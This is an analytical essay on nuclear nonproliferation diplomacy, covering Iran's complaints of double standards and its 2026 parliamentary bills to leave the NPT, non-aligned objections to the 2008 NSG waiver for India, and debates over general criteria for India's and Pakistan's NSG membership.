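Iranian officials still accuse the West of a double standard, but they now have a different country in mind. In September 2022 President Ebrahim Raisi told the UN General Assembly that "Countries that have to be disarmed are rewarded" while countries that kept their commitments lost their rights, according to UN News. The description of rewarded countries could apply to India, but Raisi did not name it. His main grievance was that the United States had left the 2015 agreement while Iran was complying with it. He added that Iran had 2 per cent of the world's nuclear programmes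 but received 35 per cent of the inspections. Those figures are weaker evidence of a double standard than they sound, because the IAEA concentrates its inspections where a country's duties and past conduct require them.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. Israel attacked the day after the agency's board had found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost twenty years. That October an Iranian diplomat told a UN General Assembly committee that the attacks had struck at the core of the NPT's integrity (Rahimi Majd, 2025, *Statement by Mr. Hassan Rahimi Majd*). He complained that Israel stayed outside the treaty, had nuclear weapons and escaped accountability with Western support. He saw a double standard in the attempt by Britain, France and Germany to bring back the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had ended.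 He also criticised AUKUS, the defence partnership under which Australia is to receive nuclear-powered submarines, and NATO's reliance on nuclear weapons. None of these complaints concerned India.

It was absent again in November 2026, when the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and the Iranian foreign ministry repeated the old exchange about joining the NPT and staying out, this time over Israel. Grossi said that he would be guilty of a double standard only if Israel belonged to the NPT and he treated it differently from Iran. He added that he would like every country to join. Europa Press' *Teherán rechaza los argumentos del director del OIEA* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, replied that Grossi was confusing formal legal status with impartiality. Baqaei argued that if Iran was held to account because it was a member, Israel's absence should not permanently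 shield it from demands that it join and accept full inspection. He cited a 1995 resolution in which NPT members called on all states in the Middle East to do both.

Baqaei's second complaint was that Grossi had condemned attacks around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, but when the targets were Iranian had said only in general terms that nobody should attack nuclear sites. Webindia123's *IAEA cannot demand inspections of Iranian nuclear sites without condemning US-Israeli strikes* (2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand to inspect the bombed facilities until it condemned the attacks. He also said that all of Iran's facilities had been under IAEA supervision, although Natanz was secret for years.

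Israel is a more useful example for Iran than India ever was. It is in the same region, it has attacked Iran, and Iranian governments treat it as an enemy, whereas they have wanted trade with India. Iran's complaint has also changed since 2008, when it objected that a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty was receiving nuclear trade. Israel has received no exemption from the suppliers, and Iran now objects that other governments tolerate Israel's arsenal and help Israel attack inspected sites in a treaty member. Israel's arsenal is decades older than the India waiver, so Iran could make its present case even if the suppliers had never exempted India.

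### The bills to leave the treaty

The attacks turned Iran's complaint about NPT membership into a proposal to leave the treaty. The United States and Israel began a second, larger campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. A memorandum signed in June was meant to end the war and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, but that period ended on 17 August without one, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

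On 20 September news reports said that the Iranian lawmaker Hossein Ali Haji-Deligani had submitted a proposal, under parliament's most urgent procedure, to leave the NPT. He argued that after two rounds of attacks membership had brought Iran nothing but harm, according to Veto's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reported that many other lawmakers said the same and wanted to speed up the bill.

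Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's national security committee, disagreed. Veto reported his view that Iran would not leave, because senior officials had given instructions against it. He thought that Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could hurt Iran, since China and Russia might distance themselves.

Iran's leaders have used the possibility of withdrawing from the treaty mainly as a threat. Xinhua reported that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that its decision would depend on American behaviour. By November he was suggesting that Iran could leave if hostilities resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). Early that month, the foreign ministry said that Iran still adhered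 to all the treaty's provisions.

Two months after Haji-Deligani asked for the fastest procedure, Iran was still a member of the treaty, and parliament was waiting for higher authorities to decide. Its deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, had said in late September that it would consider the proposal and examine the international implications, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). On 23 November the chairman of its national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said that members had drafted and registered bills to withdraw, and that parliament would act urgently once the state concluded that Iran should leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

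Supporters of withdrawal have based their case on the bombing. Haji-Deligani cited the two rounds of attacks, and another lawmaker, Qashqavi, questioned the treaty's relevance after the strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Their claim that membership brings only losses resembles the reply Iran's defenders could make in 2008, but the losses they describe are destroyed facilities, not reactors that went to India. If Iran does leave, the India waiver will be at most a minor reason.

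## Why non-aligned and other treaty members objected

Iran's complaint about the India waiver was easy to dismiss because Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors, but most of the other NPT members that objected had kept their promises. Many belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of about 120 mostly developing countries and the largest bloc at the treaty's meetings. They based their case on a commitment about nuclear exports that the treaty's members made in 1995, when they agreed to keep the treaty in force permanently.

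### The 1995 commitment

The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide how long to extend it. South Africa, a recent member, had first sought support for a series of 25-year extensions. It could not unite enough other non-aligned countries behind the idea and, under pressure from the United States and its allies, came to support a permanent extension, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. South Africa proposed accompanying the extension with a set of principles that would serve as a "lodestar" without amending the treaty.

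The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopted its *Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* on 11 May, according to NTI. Under paragraph 12, any new arrangement to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state should require the buyer to accept full-scope safeguards and make a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. The suppliers' 1992 rule contained only the first condition. India, which the treaty classes as a non-nuclear-weapon state, met neither condition. Paragraph 16 adds that the treaty's non-nuclear members should get "preferential treatment" in the promotion of peaceful nuclear energy.

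The non-aligned countries do not seem to have been the main advocates of the export conditions. A committee at the same conference debated a similar paragraph on 4 May, and the *Summary Record of the 9th Meeting* (1995) shows that Austria had proposed the word "full-scope". Iran wanted to delete the paragraph, arguing that other parts of the document covered the subject. Russia asked to limit the condition to new arrangements so that it would not apply retroactively. China insisted on putting "full-scope" in brackets, as not yet agreed, unless the committee accepted the Russian change. The final principles included both "new" and "full-scope".

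Paragraph 12 probably won few votes for the permanent extension. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, wrote that the extension became possible only when members also adopted a resolution on the Middle East (Dhanapala (2010), in *Evaluating the 2010 NPT Review Conference*). The resolution called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction there, which would require Israel to disarm.

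Members could rely on a promise even if they had not asked for it. When they made the treaty permanent in 1995, they gave up the chance to bargain over its renewal, and they cannot get it back. The NAM describes the 1995 decisions as a package, while some other governments have preferred to treat each one as independent. If the decisions were a package, the suppliers who approved the India waiver withdrew part of what members received for making the treaty permanent. Nearly all of those suppliers had taken part in the 1995 decision.

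### The argument about fairness

*Is the NPT too big to fail?* (Gaillot, 2026) calls the treaty's exchange of nonproliferation for disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy a "grand bargain". After 2008, India could buy reactors and fuel as treaty members could, while keeping its nuclear weapons.

Members objected because they had permanently given up nuclear weapons in exchange for access to nuclear trade, and India now had that access without giving up its own weapons. The India exception did not take any trade away from them, since a company that sells a reactor to India can still sell one to Indonesia, but it gave them reason to question why they had needed to give up weapons to get the same access.

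This argument is strongest for countries that could have built a bomb. South Africa had nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the treaty. Many other members never had the means or the wish to build any, and they mainly gained their neighbours' promise not to build them either. The waiver left that benefit intact, unless it tempted a neighbour to leave the treaty.

Members also complain that suppliers set conditions beyond those in the treaty. On 4 May 2026, Libya, speaking for the Arab Group of states, objected to exporters' extra conditions on sales to treaty members and to the "imbalance" between IAEA safeguards for members and for non-members, according to UN Transcripts' *Main Committee II* (2026), an automatically generated record. In this view, suppliers were adding conditions for countries that had opened all their facilities to inspectors, after waiving the most important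 condition for India, which had not. The suppliers' 2011 guidelines did leave members one advantage by ruling out enrichment and reprocessing sales to India.

The way governments made the exception raised a separate problem of legitimacy. The treaty's full membership had adopted the export conditions, but the 45 members of the NSG set them aside for India, and most treaty members did not belong to that group. Many non-aligned countries already regarded the NSG as a cartel, according to *The 2010 NPT Review Conference* (Potter, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), an account from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Even if India had made larger concessions, the countries that had relied on the rule would have had no say in whether those concessions were enough.

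For most of these governments, however, the main injustice in the treaty is the slow pace of disarmament. Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, places the main responsibility for stopping the treaty's decline on the nuclear-weapon states. She thinks the treaty needs a credible new commitment to disarmament and a return of trust and reciprocity. The Non-Aligned Movement goes further and makes disarmament the basis of the whole system. Uganda said on its behalf in April 2026 that "non-proliferation derives its legitimacy from the larger objective of nuclear disarmament" (*Statement by the Republic of Uganda*, 2026).

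The dispute over disarmament is also about fairness. In 2010 France and Russia said that complete disarmament had to wait for the right security conditions. Brazil, Ireland and South Africa replied that countries without nuclear weapons had not asked for special security conditions when they gave up the option of building such weapons. This complaint was old and would have existed without the India waiver, but the waiver was a new example of the nuclear-weapon states treating a commitment to the other members as something they could put off or set aside.

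### The 2010 debate on India

Treaty members could first debate the waiver at a full Review Conference in May 2010, when 172 of them met in New York. The United States and the other nuclear-weapon states had great influence in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but they had less at the conference because 116 of the treaty's members belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement.

Potter and colleagues report that the committee on nonproliferation spent "considerable time" on the Additional Protocol, export controls, conditions of supply and the US–India deal. Dhanapala, who was also following the conference, wrote that the deal "featured lightly in the discussions". The two accounts are compatible if he meant the conference as a whole. The committee's time was also divided among four subjects, only one of which was the deal. India was therefore a minor issue for the conference, although one committee discussed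 it substantially.

Some members called the suppliers' waiver a violation of Article I of the treaty, which forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others build nuclear weapons. This claim was hard to defend because the sales were for inspected civil facilities and any help to India's weapons programme was indirect. Many members made the better-founded objection that the waiver contradicted the 1995 decision.

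The non-aligned countries then tried to strengthen that decision by proposing that the 1995 conditions apply to existing supply arrangements as well as new ones. This would have removed the limit Russia had asked for fifteen years earlier and covered contracts already signed with India. Arab governments pushed hardest for the change. Potter and colleagues thought these governments were mainly trying to prevent a similar deal for Israel or Pakistan, and Dhanapala also noted fears that Israel would be next.

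Most NSG members did not want to defend the waiver openly. The United States said it was willing to reaffirm the 1995 principles, but as a political obligation, not a legal one. It also said it would not change its position on the India deal whatever the conference decided. France supported the United States.

The American position was legally sound. The principles were a conference decision on what supply arrangements "should" require, and South Africa had said from the start that the idea was not an amendment. But the argument hurt the United States, because many delegates concluded that governments could carry out the conference decisions they liked and disown the rest. The United States was also asking the conference to endorse stricter inspections and penalties for leaving the treaty, and any decision on those would also have been political rather than legally binding.

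The final document settled the matter with vague wording. It urged exporters to ensure that their sales did not "directly or indirectly" assist the development of nuclear weapons and conformed fully to the 1995 decision. The United States could accept this while continuing to sell to India. According to Dhanapala, members acknowledged that they could not undo the Indian deal but insisted that there be no more exceptions. The Diplomat's *Grappling With Nuclear Asia* (2010) reported that delegates feared further waivers would remove one of the few disincentives to staying outside the treaty. Dhanapala doubted that the wording would stop China from supplying reactors to Pakistan, and China went on to supply them.

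### How Israel came to be named alone

The final document had two parts. One reviewed the previous five years, and the conference's president issued it on his own responsibility because members could not agree on it. The other was a plan of action, which all members adopted by consensus.

A draft of the action plan included a paragraph calling on India and Pakistan to join the treaty. The United States insisted on removing it, Potter and colleagues report. They give no reason, but the Obama administration was carrying out the nuclear deal with India and had an obvious interest in sparing India criticism. The section on the Middle East, however, still recalled "the importance of Israel's accession to the treaty", because Arab governments would not give up this language, which they had won at the 2000 conference. Israel was therefore the only one of the three countries named in the action plan.

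Senior Israeli officials protested vehemently. The United States had accepted the wording to save the conference, but immediately afterwards it publicly deplored the decision to single out Israel, cast doubt on the Middle East conference it had just agreed to help organise, and complained that the document did not name Iran. Potter and colleagues suggest that removing the paragraph may have been "ill-considered", because it probably added to Israel's feeling that its closest ally had neglected it.

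According to Dhanapala, many observers thought the American complaint disingenuous because the document only recalled the wording of 2000. He added that the document also called on India, Israel and Pakistan to join the treaty, and that the United States had not objected to this. The Diplomat also reported an appeal to India and Pakistan by name. Potter and colleagues found neither country named in the action plan, the part that carried the authority of all the members, so these passages must have been in the president's review.

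The conference depended on agreement about disarmament and, above all, the Middle East, and the disputes over India never threatened it. Once Egypt had an agreement on a Middle East conference, it persuaded the other non-aligned countries to accept much weaker language on disarmament than they had wanted. They also accepted the compromise on nuclear exports, though any of them could have held up the final document over India.

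### The non-aligned position in 2025 and 2026

The NAM has continued to oppose nuclear trade with countries outside the treaty. In 2024 it reaffirmed paragraph 12 of the 1995 principles, according to a record of the Preparatory Committee for the 2026 NPT Review Conference. *Safeguards* (2025), a working paper that the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT submitted in April, is stricter. It makes both full-scope safeguards and adherence to the treaty conditions for "any cooperation in the nuclear area" with a non-member, which in effect limits cooperation to countries that have joined.

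The same paper calls for a ban, "without exception", on transferring nuclear equipment, materials or assistance to countries outside the treaty. The ban is one of the listed aims for new safeguards agreements that the NAM wants the five nuclear-weapon states to accept. A companion paper, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT's *Verification* (2025), uses the same wording. The ban would be broader than the 1995 commitment because it would cover existing contracts as well as new ones, and scientific and technological help.

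The Non-Aligned Movement submitted nine updated working papers to the 2026 Review Conference, which ended without an agreed text. In the general debate on 27 April, Uganda repeated the two conditions for nuclear cooperation. The movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), prepared for the committee on nonproliferation on 4 May, also includes them. Neither statement includes the words "without exception". Group speakers had eight minutes, and when Indonesia shortened its text to fit, it left out the paragraph on nuclear supply but kept its appeals about Israel and the Middle East.

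None of these papers and statements mentions India by name. The Arab Group came closer in the same committee by expressing concern about "any further attempts" to exempt a non-member from the suppliers' rules. "Further" evidently refers to the India waiver, but the rest of the statement was largely about Israel. The group also criticised governments that overlook "friendly proliferation", meaning the spread of nuclear weapons to countries they like. Mexico rejected that term too.

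### How strongly members felt about it

Any NSG member could have blocked the waiver in 2008, but neither South Africa, a NAM member, nor Brazil, a NAM observer, did so. Potter and colleagues note that several important NAM members and observers had approved the exemption. South Africa had stronger grounds for resentment than almost any other country, since it had given up nuclear weapons and proposed the 1995 principles, and it could have vetoed the waiver if it considered it a serious betrayal.

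American pressure may explain part of this, since a country that blocked the waiver would have offended both the United States and India. If so, these governments still valued good relations with the two countries more than the 1995 commitment.

India's membership in the NAM also made it awkward for other members to criticize it. India could not veto the movement's papers on the NPT, because only the NAM countries that have joined the treaty adopt them. But its partners had other dealings with India and little reason to attack it by name. Arab governments felt no such restraint towards Israel, and in their 2026 statements non-aligned countries repeatedly call on Israel to join the treaty. The movement's position on nuclear exports has therefore been most useful as a warning against a future exception for Israel.

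This suggests that the objection was sincere but few governments were willing to give up much for it. They wanted to keep the 1995 commitment in force for the next case, and most had accepted that India would keep its exemption.

### Whether the waiver explains resistance to stricter inspections

Any practical consequences of the grievance should be visible in the debate over the Additional Protocol. Western governments wanted the 2010 conference to recognise the protocol as the standard for inspections under the treaty and as a condition of nuclear supply. An early draft tied the protocol directly to the treaty's safeguards article, which would have called into question whether countries without one were complying with the treaty. One delegation said that it had arrived in compliance and "would not leave in noncompliance".

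Egypt, Brazil and South Africa led the successful opposition, and the conference encouraged all members to adopt the protocol but left it voluntary. Brazil and South Africa had both let the India waiver pass, so they probably did not resist out of anger at it.

Opponents of the protocol had other reasons too. Dhanapala reports that they saw it as an infringement of their sovereignty and as one more duty for countries that already carried most of the treaty's burdens, while the nuclear-weapon states carried hardly any. Several leading NAM members refused new nonproliferation measures without progress on disarmament. Egypt also objected because Israel's facilities would remain closed to inspectors whatever Egypt accepted.

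Some of the resistance was older than the India deal. Ten years before Bush and Singh announced their plan, some developing countries were already asking for better access to nuclear technology in return for more inspection. At the 1995 conference, members discussed the IAEA's plan for stronger inspections, which led to the Additional Protocol two years later. Algeria did not want to endorse a programme the agency's board had not yet approved, and China was also cautious. Iran proposed that once inspections were stronger, nuclear-weapon states should no longer deny members nuclear technology unless the IAEA had found them in breach. Indonesia supported this, but the United States and several other Western countries rejected it.

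Developing countries did not oppose the protocol as a bloc either. By 2010, 102 states, including many NAM members, were applying one, and Chile, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates openly supported it as the standard. India had also agreed to a limited protocol, so opponents could not say that the suppliers had exempted India entirely.

The waiver mattered more to the narrower question of whether exporters should check that a buyer had an Additional Protocol before approving a sale. A draft of the 2010 action plan encouraged them to consider this, and the passage became one of the most contested in the committee. Many NAM members said that new conditions would infringe their right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV. They also accused the suppliers of double standards for exempting India. The suppliers had waived full-scope safeguards for a country outside the treaty and were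 now proposing to ask treaty members for more than those safeguards.

The NAM would probably have refused on this point even without the waiver, since it had long objected to restrictions on members that already accepted full-scope safeguards. In its 2025 safeguards paper, it made the same case without mentioning India and insisted that voluntary measures "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". In May 2026 Egypt said that making the protocol mandatory would violate the treaty and upset its balance of rights and obligations. The India waiver gave opponents of stricter inspections a good example of unequal treatment, but they had taken their position for other reasons.

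## General criteria as an alternative to an exception for one country

Pakistan, China and many NPT members objected to the India waiver partly because it named a single country. The suppliers could instead have published conditions and exempted any country that met them. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) recounts that the United States considered this at first. The United States then joined France and Russia, which also wanted to sell reactors to India, in insisting on a unique exception. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* had warned that exceptions for individual countries could lead to more exceptions, and had recommended policies based on criteria.

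### India's record and Pakistan's call for equal rules

When governments make an exception for one country, they judge that country as a whole, including its past and its usefulness to them. If they use general criteria instead, they first agree on what any country must do and then check whether an applicant has done it, so a country that fails can see what it lacks.

The choice between general criteria and an exception for India has come up first over nuclear trade and then over membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The 2008 waiver covered only trade. Membership would let India help set the group's rules and veto both changes to them and Pakistan's entry.

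The Nuclear Suppliers Group already considers five factors when a country applies to join, including membership of the NPT or an equivalent treaty. But it has never said that an applicant must satisfy all five (Hibbs 2016, *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy*). In a paper circulated in May 2011, the United States argued that India could therefore join without signing the NPT. It added that members decide case by case and that admitting one country sets no precedent for others (Biswas 2015, *India's NSG Membership*).

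France, Argentina and Brazil all belonged to the NSG before they joined the NPT. France helped found the group but joined the treaty only in 1992. These are weak precedents for India, however, because France had tested a bomb before the treaty's cut-off date and could join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state whenever it liked, while Argentina and Brazil had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material.

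Biswas, an Indian analyst, argued that a country's record is a better guide than its treaty membership. Iraq, Iran and North Korea all ran secret nuclear programmes as NPT members, while India stayed outside and, in his view, had an "impeccable" record of not spreading nuclear weapons. By June 2016 India was campaigning on "merit" and Pakistan on "criteria", according to Dawn's *‘Pakistan only opposed to exclusive membership of NSG for India’* (2016). India's foreign minister, Sushma Swaraj, said India would not object to any country joining on merit. Krepon replied in an article for the Stimson Center that nobody can assess merit without standards, whether or not they are called criteria.

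India and Pakistan each preferred the test it was more likely to pass. A test based on past record favors India, largely because Pakistan's record includes the Khan network. General criteria mostly concern present and future conduct, so Pakistan could hope to meet them. China could support its ally by demanding equal rules, without having to defend Pakistan's history.

Hibbs wanted a general policy for different reasons. He thought that if members decided on India alone, they would argue about their own relations with India instead of export controls, and powerful countries would pressure the rest. He also thought such a decision would confirm many NPT members' suspicion that the suppliers acted from expediency.

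### Goldschmidt's fourteen conditions

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, proposed the most detailed criteria in the Carnegie Endowment's *NSG Membership* (2011). He thought the suppliers should have made India accept at least the obligations of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, while giving it less cooperation than treaty members without nuclear weapons receive. By then it was too late to attach those terms to the waiver, but India wanted to join the group, and the suppliers could set membership conditions that applied equally to Pakistan and Israel.

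*India, Pakistan and the NSG* (Stewart and Sultan, 2019) compares the two countries' records, which helps to show how each would fare under general criteria. Ian Stewart and Adil Sultan wrote it as researchers at King's College London. Stewart had worked for the British defence ministry and Sultan for the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The table applies Goldschmidt's conditions and notes where an answer has changed since he wrote.

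| Goldschmidt's condition | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Undertake to follow the NPT's articles on not spreading weapons, safeguarding exports and pursuing disarmament | No formal undertaking | No formal undertaking |
| 2. Make all new nuclear facilities outside existing military sites eligible for IAEA safeguards | No; India decides which facilities are civil | No; willing to include future civilian facilities |
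| 3. Ratify an Additional Protocol | Not in 2011; yes since 2014, though a narrow one | No |
| 4. Not be in material breach of a safeguards agreement | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Export listed goods to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they have full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol | No; requires only "relevant" safeguards | Partly; its rules imply full-scope safeguards |
| 6. Have laws that put the NSG guidelines into effect | Yes | Yes, but had issued no nuclear export licences by 2019 |
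| 7. Share information when it blocks exports of unlisted goods over weapons concerns | No known commitment | No known commitment |
| 8. Sign and ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, with ratification taking effect once the United States and China ratify | No | No |
| 9. Maintain a moratorium on nuclear tests until that treaty is in force | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Carry out binding Security Council resolutions on proliferation and terrorism | Broadly yes | Disputed, because of reports that it supports militant groups |
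| 11. Adhere to the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits missile exports | By its own promise in 2011; a member since 2016 | Partly; its export lists follow the regime's |
| 12. Ratify the amended convention on protecting nuclear material | Yes | Not in 2011; yes since 2016 |
| 13. Join the convention against nuclear terrorism | Yes | Had not signed by 2019 |
| 14. Support an immediate start to talks on a treaty to end production of bomb material | Yes | No; it blocks them |

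If partial and disputed answers count as failures, India met eight conditions in 2011 and meets nine now, while Pakistan met three and now meets four. Neither country would qualify. Pakistan could meet several more conditions by signing documents, but to qualify it would also have to reverse its policy on bomb material. India's most important failures are on new facilities and the test ban, where compliance would restrict its weapons programme.

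Goldschmidt tried to make the test ban easier to accept. Under his proposal, neither country would be fully bound until the United States and China were, and either could withdraw if another state in the region tested. He conceded that some NSG members did not meet all fourteen conditions, but thought it legitimate to ask more of countries that refused full-scope safeguards.

The larger difficulty was that the suppliers had already given India what it most needed. Stewart and Sultan thought membership would bring India recognition of its status but little additional access to nuclear trade. The NSG would have had more leverage in 2008, when India still needed fuel and reactors.

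### A plan to bring China's sales under common rules

A month after Goldschmidt's proposal, his Carnegie colleagues Dalton, Hibbs and Perkovich (2011) published *A Criteria-Based Approach to Nuclear Cooperation With Pakistan*. It proposed that the NSG set criteria by which any country without full-scope safeguards could qualify for nuclear trade, separately from any decision on membership. Pakistan would then have a route to legitimate trade, and China could put its reactor sales through the group instead of claiming that they were already agreed.

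Dalton described the conditions to Chinese experts in Beijing that November, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Pakistan would accept the same nonproliferation commitments as India, including an Additional Protocol and a test moratorium. It would also improve the safety and physical protection of its nuclear sites, show restraint in producing bomb material and do more against terrorism. If India and Pakistan later joined the group, the same criteria, path and timing would apply to both.

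The plan required China to give up a sale it could make without anyone's permission. In return, Dalton and colleagues proposed that foreign companies license modern reactor technology to China, which could then become a major reactor exporter and earn far more than it could from two old-fashioned reactors in Pakistan. China was reviewing its nuclear plans after the March 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and seemed likely to move to modern foreign designs. Dalton added that China should suspend construction in Pakistan until safety and security improved.

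One Chinese expert replied that an accident was unlikely because China had a perfect nuclear safety record, and another suggested that the United States should lead by example and help build criteria in layers. China went ahead with the two reactors and later began exporting modern reactors of its own design without accepting the bargain.

Hibbs had expected fierce opposition from people who regarded the treaty's cut-off date as fixed. He answered that without criteria, China and Pakistan would go ahead with their trade without conditions, and they did. His argument also explains why the plan failed. China and Pakistan already had the trade, and neither valued the respectability that criteria could offer enough to accept delays or limits.

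### The applications of 2016

India and Pakistan both applied to join the NSG in May 2016, so the group had to decide whether to treat them by a common standard. The US secretary of state, John Kerry, argued from India's record. *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (Kimball, 2016) reports that he wrote to sceptical governments that India was "like-minded" and asked them not to block its admission. Diplomats told Kimball that many in the group worried the decision would be "politically based" rather than based on criteria. The annual meeting in Seoul that June ended without agreement.

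China took two positions that are hard to reconcile. During the Seoul meeting, its chief arms control official, Wang Qun, said in an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that NPT membership was a mandatory standard and that repeated exceptions would make the system collapse. In November the ministry asked the group to agree on a formula "non-discriminatory and applicable to all non-NPT states" before considering individual countries (*NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process*, 2016). But if treaty membership is mandatory, no formula can admit a country outside the treaty. The rule would apply equally to all countries and would exclude both India and China's ally Pakistan.

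Hibbs reports that many members concluded from such statements that China was not serious about admitting Pakistan. China had also said it would not support India while the United States kept China out of the missile regime, a condition unrelated to India's qualifications. China's demand for a common standard was therefore probably at least partly a way to keep India out.

Other governments had more sincere reasons to want criteria, and Krepon thought China would have been alone without their support. Estimates of their number depend on the source. The Observer Research Foundation (2016), an Indian think tank, wrote that about 40 of the 48 members wanted to admit India at once. An article in South Asian Voices that favoured Pakistan's case put the number supporting China's call for criteria at 12 or more. Some governments may be in both counts, because Kimball found that several public supporters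 of India had also asked for more consultations on a common approach.

### Grossi's draft terms

The group asked Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who later became head of the IAEA, to look for a compromise. On 6 December 2016 he circulated a draft of nine commitments for applicants outside the NPT, which the Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation* reproduced. An applicant would:

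1. separate its civilian nuclear facilities from the others;
2. declare the civilian ones to the IAEA;
3. have a safeguards agreement covering them;
4. have an Additional Protocol for them;
5. keep imported items out of uninspected facilities;
6. promise not to test a nuclear weapon;
7. describe its plans for supporting the test ban treaty;
8. support nonproliferation and disarmament;
9. agree not to stand alone in blocking another applicant from outside the NPT.

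By then India had taken the first four steps, as it had promised in return for its waiver. Pakistan had taken none of them in the required form. Its civilian facilities were all under inspection, but only through separate agreements for particular sites, as they still are in 2026. Both countries had made the fifth promise and were observing test moratoriums. Either could have written the statements in points seven and eight. On the ninth point, according to Hibbs, Grossi got India to agree in principle not to obstruct Pakistan.

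Critics said the draft terms fitted India, and the evidence is strong. The Arms Control Association pointed out that India would not have to do anything beyond what it had promised in September 2008. The draft did not require applicants to sign the test ban treaty, although every NSG member had signed it. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016) reports that several governments had asked for signing to be required of all applicants.

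But the terms did not shut Pakistan out. According to the article in South Asian Voices, Pakistan could accept an Additional Protocol and a formal separation, since its civilian and military programmes already ran separately. Pakistan was at a disadvantage because India could claim to qualify at once, while Pakistan would first have to negotiate with the IAEA. India's promise would protect Pakistan only against an Indian veto, and Stewart and Sultan report that Pakistani officials feared other members would block Pakistan on India's behalf. Even as a member, Pakistan would have needed a separate waiver to import reactors from the rest of the group.

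Members did not agree on the draft, and the effort slowed while the Trump administration settled its policy. India was still seeking entry in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed its support, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach*.

### Problems that criteria do not solve

Hibbs had warned ten months before Grossi's draft that members might choose factors to fit India, which would amount to another exception. A condition on past exports would favour India, while one on safety regulation would have put Pakistan ahead. An IAEA mission in 2014 described Pakistan's nuclear safety regulator as independent and competent, whereas a mission to India in 2015 recommended that the government put its regulator's independence into law. Any list of conditions will suit some applicants better than others, but a written list lets other governments see the bias and propose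 changes, as they did over the test ban.

Governments would also have to agree that an applicant had met the conditions. Another article in South Asian Voices gives the example of Kazakhstan and the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on goods used in chemical and biological weapons. The group has published criteria, and Kazakhstan says it meets them. But a leaked American document from 2009 shows that the United States opposed Kazakhstan's entry because of unresolved questions about its chemical weapons declaration. Members of the NSG could likewise say that Pakistan's export controls were untested. Conditions that anyone can check, such as whether an Additional Protocol is in force, are harder to dispute, but a government with a veto can still refuse an applicant that meets all of them.

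Open criteria could also benefit more countries than a single exception would. In 2007 Israel proposed criteria for nuclear trade with countries outside the NPT. Stewart and Sultan think Israel dropped the idea on American advice because the proposal might have complicated India's case. Arab governments would have strongly opposed any terms that Israel could meet. Criteria might appeal even to a country thinking of leaving the NPT, unless they applied only to countries that had never joined. They would then in effect be an exception for India, Pakistan and Israel.

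The suppliers would have given up less than it seems by admitting Pakistan to legitimate trade, because China was already selling it reactors. In return, they could have gained commitments that neither China nor the India waiver had secured, but only if the conditions were demanding. Under Grossi's terms, they would have gained little from India and mainly wider inspection rights from Pakistan. Goldschmidt's terms would have given treaty members more, but neither India nor Pakistan has shown any willingness to accept all of them.

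## Whether the nonproliferation regime weakened after 2008

The NSG has never agreed on general criteria, so its 1992 rule still applies to every non-nuclear-weapon state except India. Between 2005 and 2008, critics and defenders of the deal predicted how such an exception would affect the nonproliferation regime (the NPT and the inspections and export controls that support it). Enough time has passed to check most of their predictions.

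### What critics and defenders expected

Einhorn gave a full version of the critics' case in a 2005 article that Outlook India published. He expected other suppliers to become less inhibited about risky trade with "their own special friends", such as Iran for Russia and Pakistan for China. He also expected the NSG to resist tighter rules, and countries considering a bomb to see fewer drawbacks to building one. More generally, he thought that if the United States, the leading opponent of proliferation, put other foreign policy goals first, other governments would feel free to do the same.

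The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *A Realist Case for Conditioning the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* also argued that hastily giving India the benefits of treaty membership would devalue the restraint of countries such as Argentina, Sweden and South Korea. A 2007 Carnegie Endowment analysis criticized Washington for accepting India as a "legitimate" reprocessing state while trying to persuade treaty members to rely on foreign fuel suppliers instead of acquiring enrichment and reprocessing technologies.

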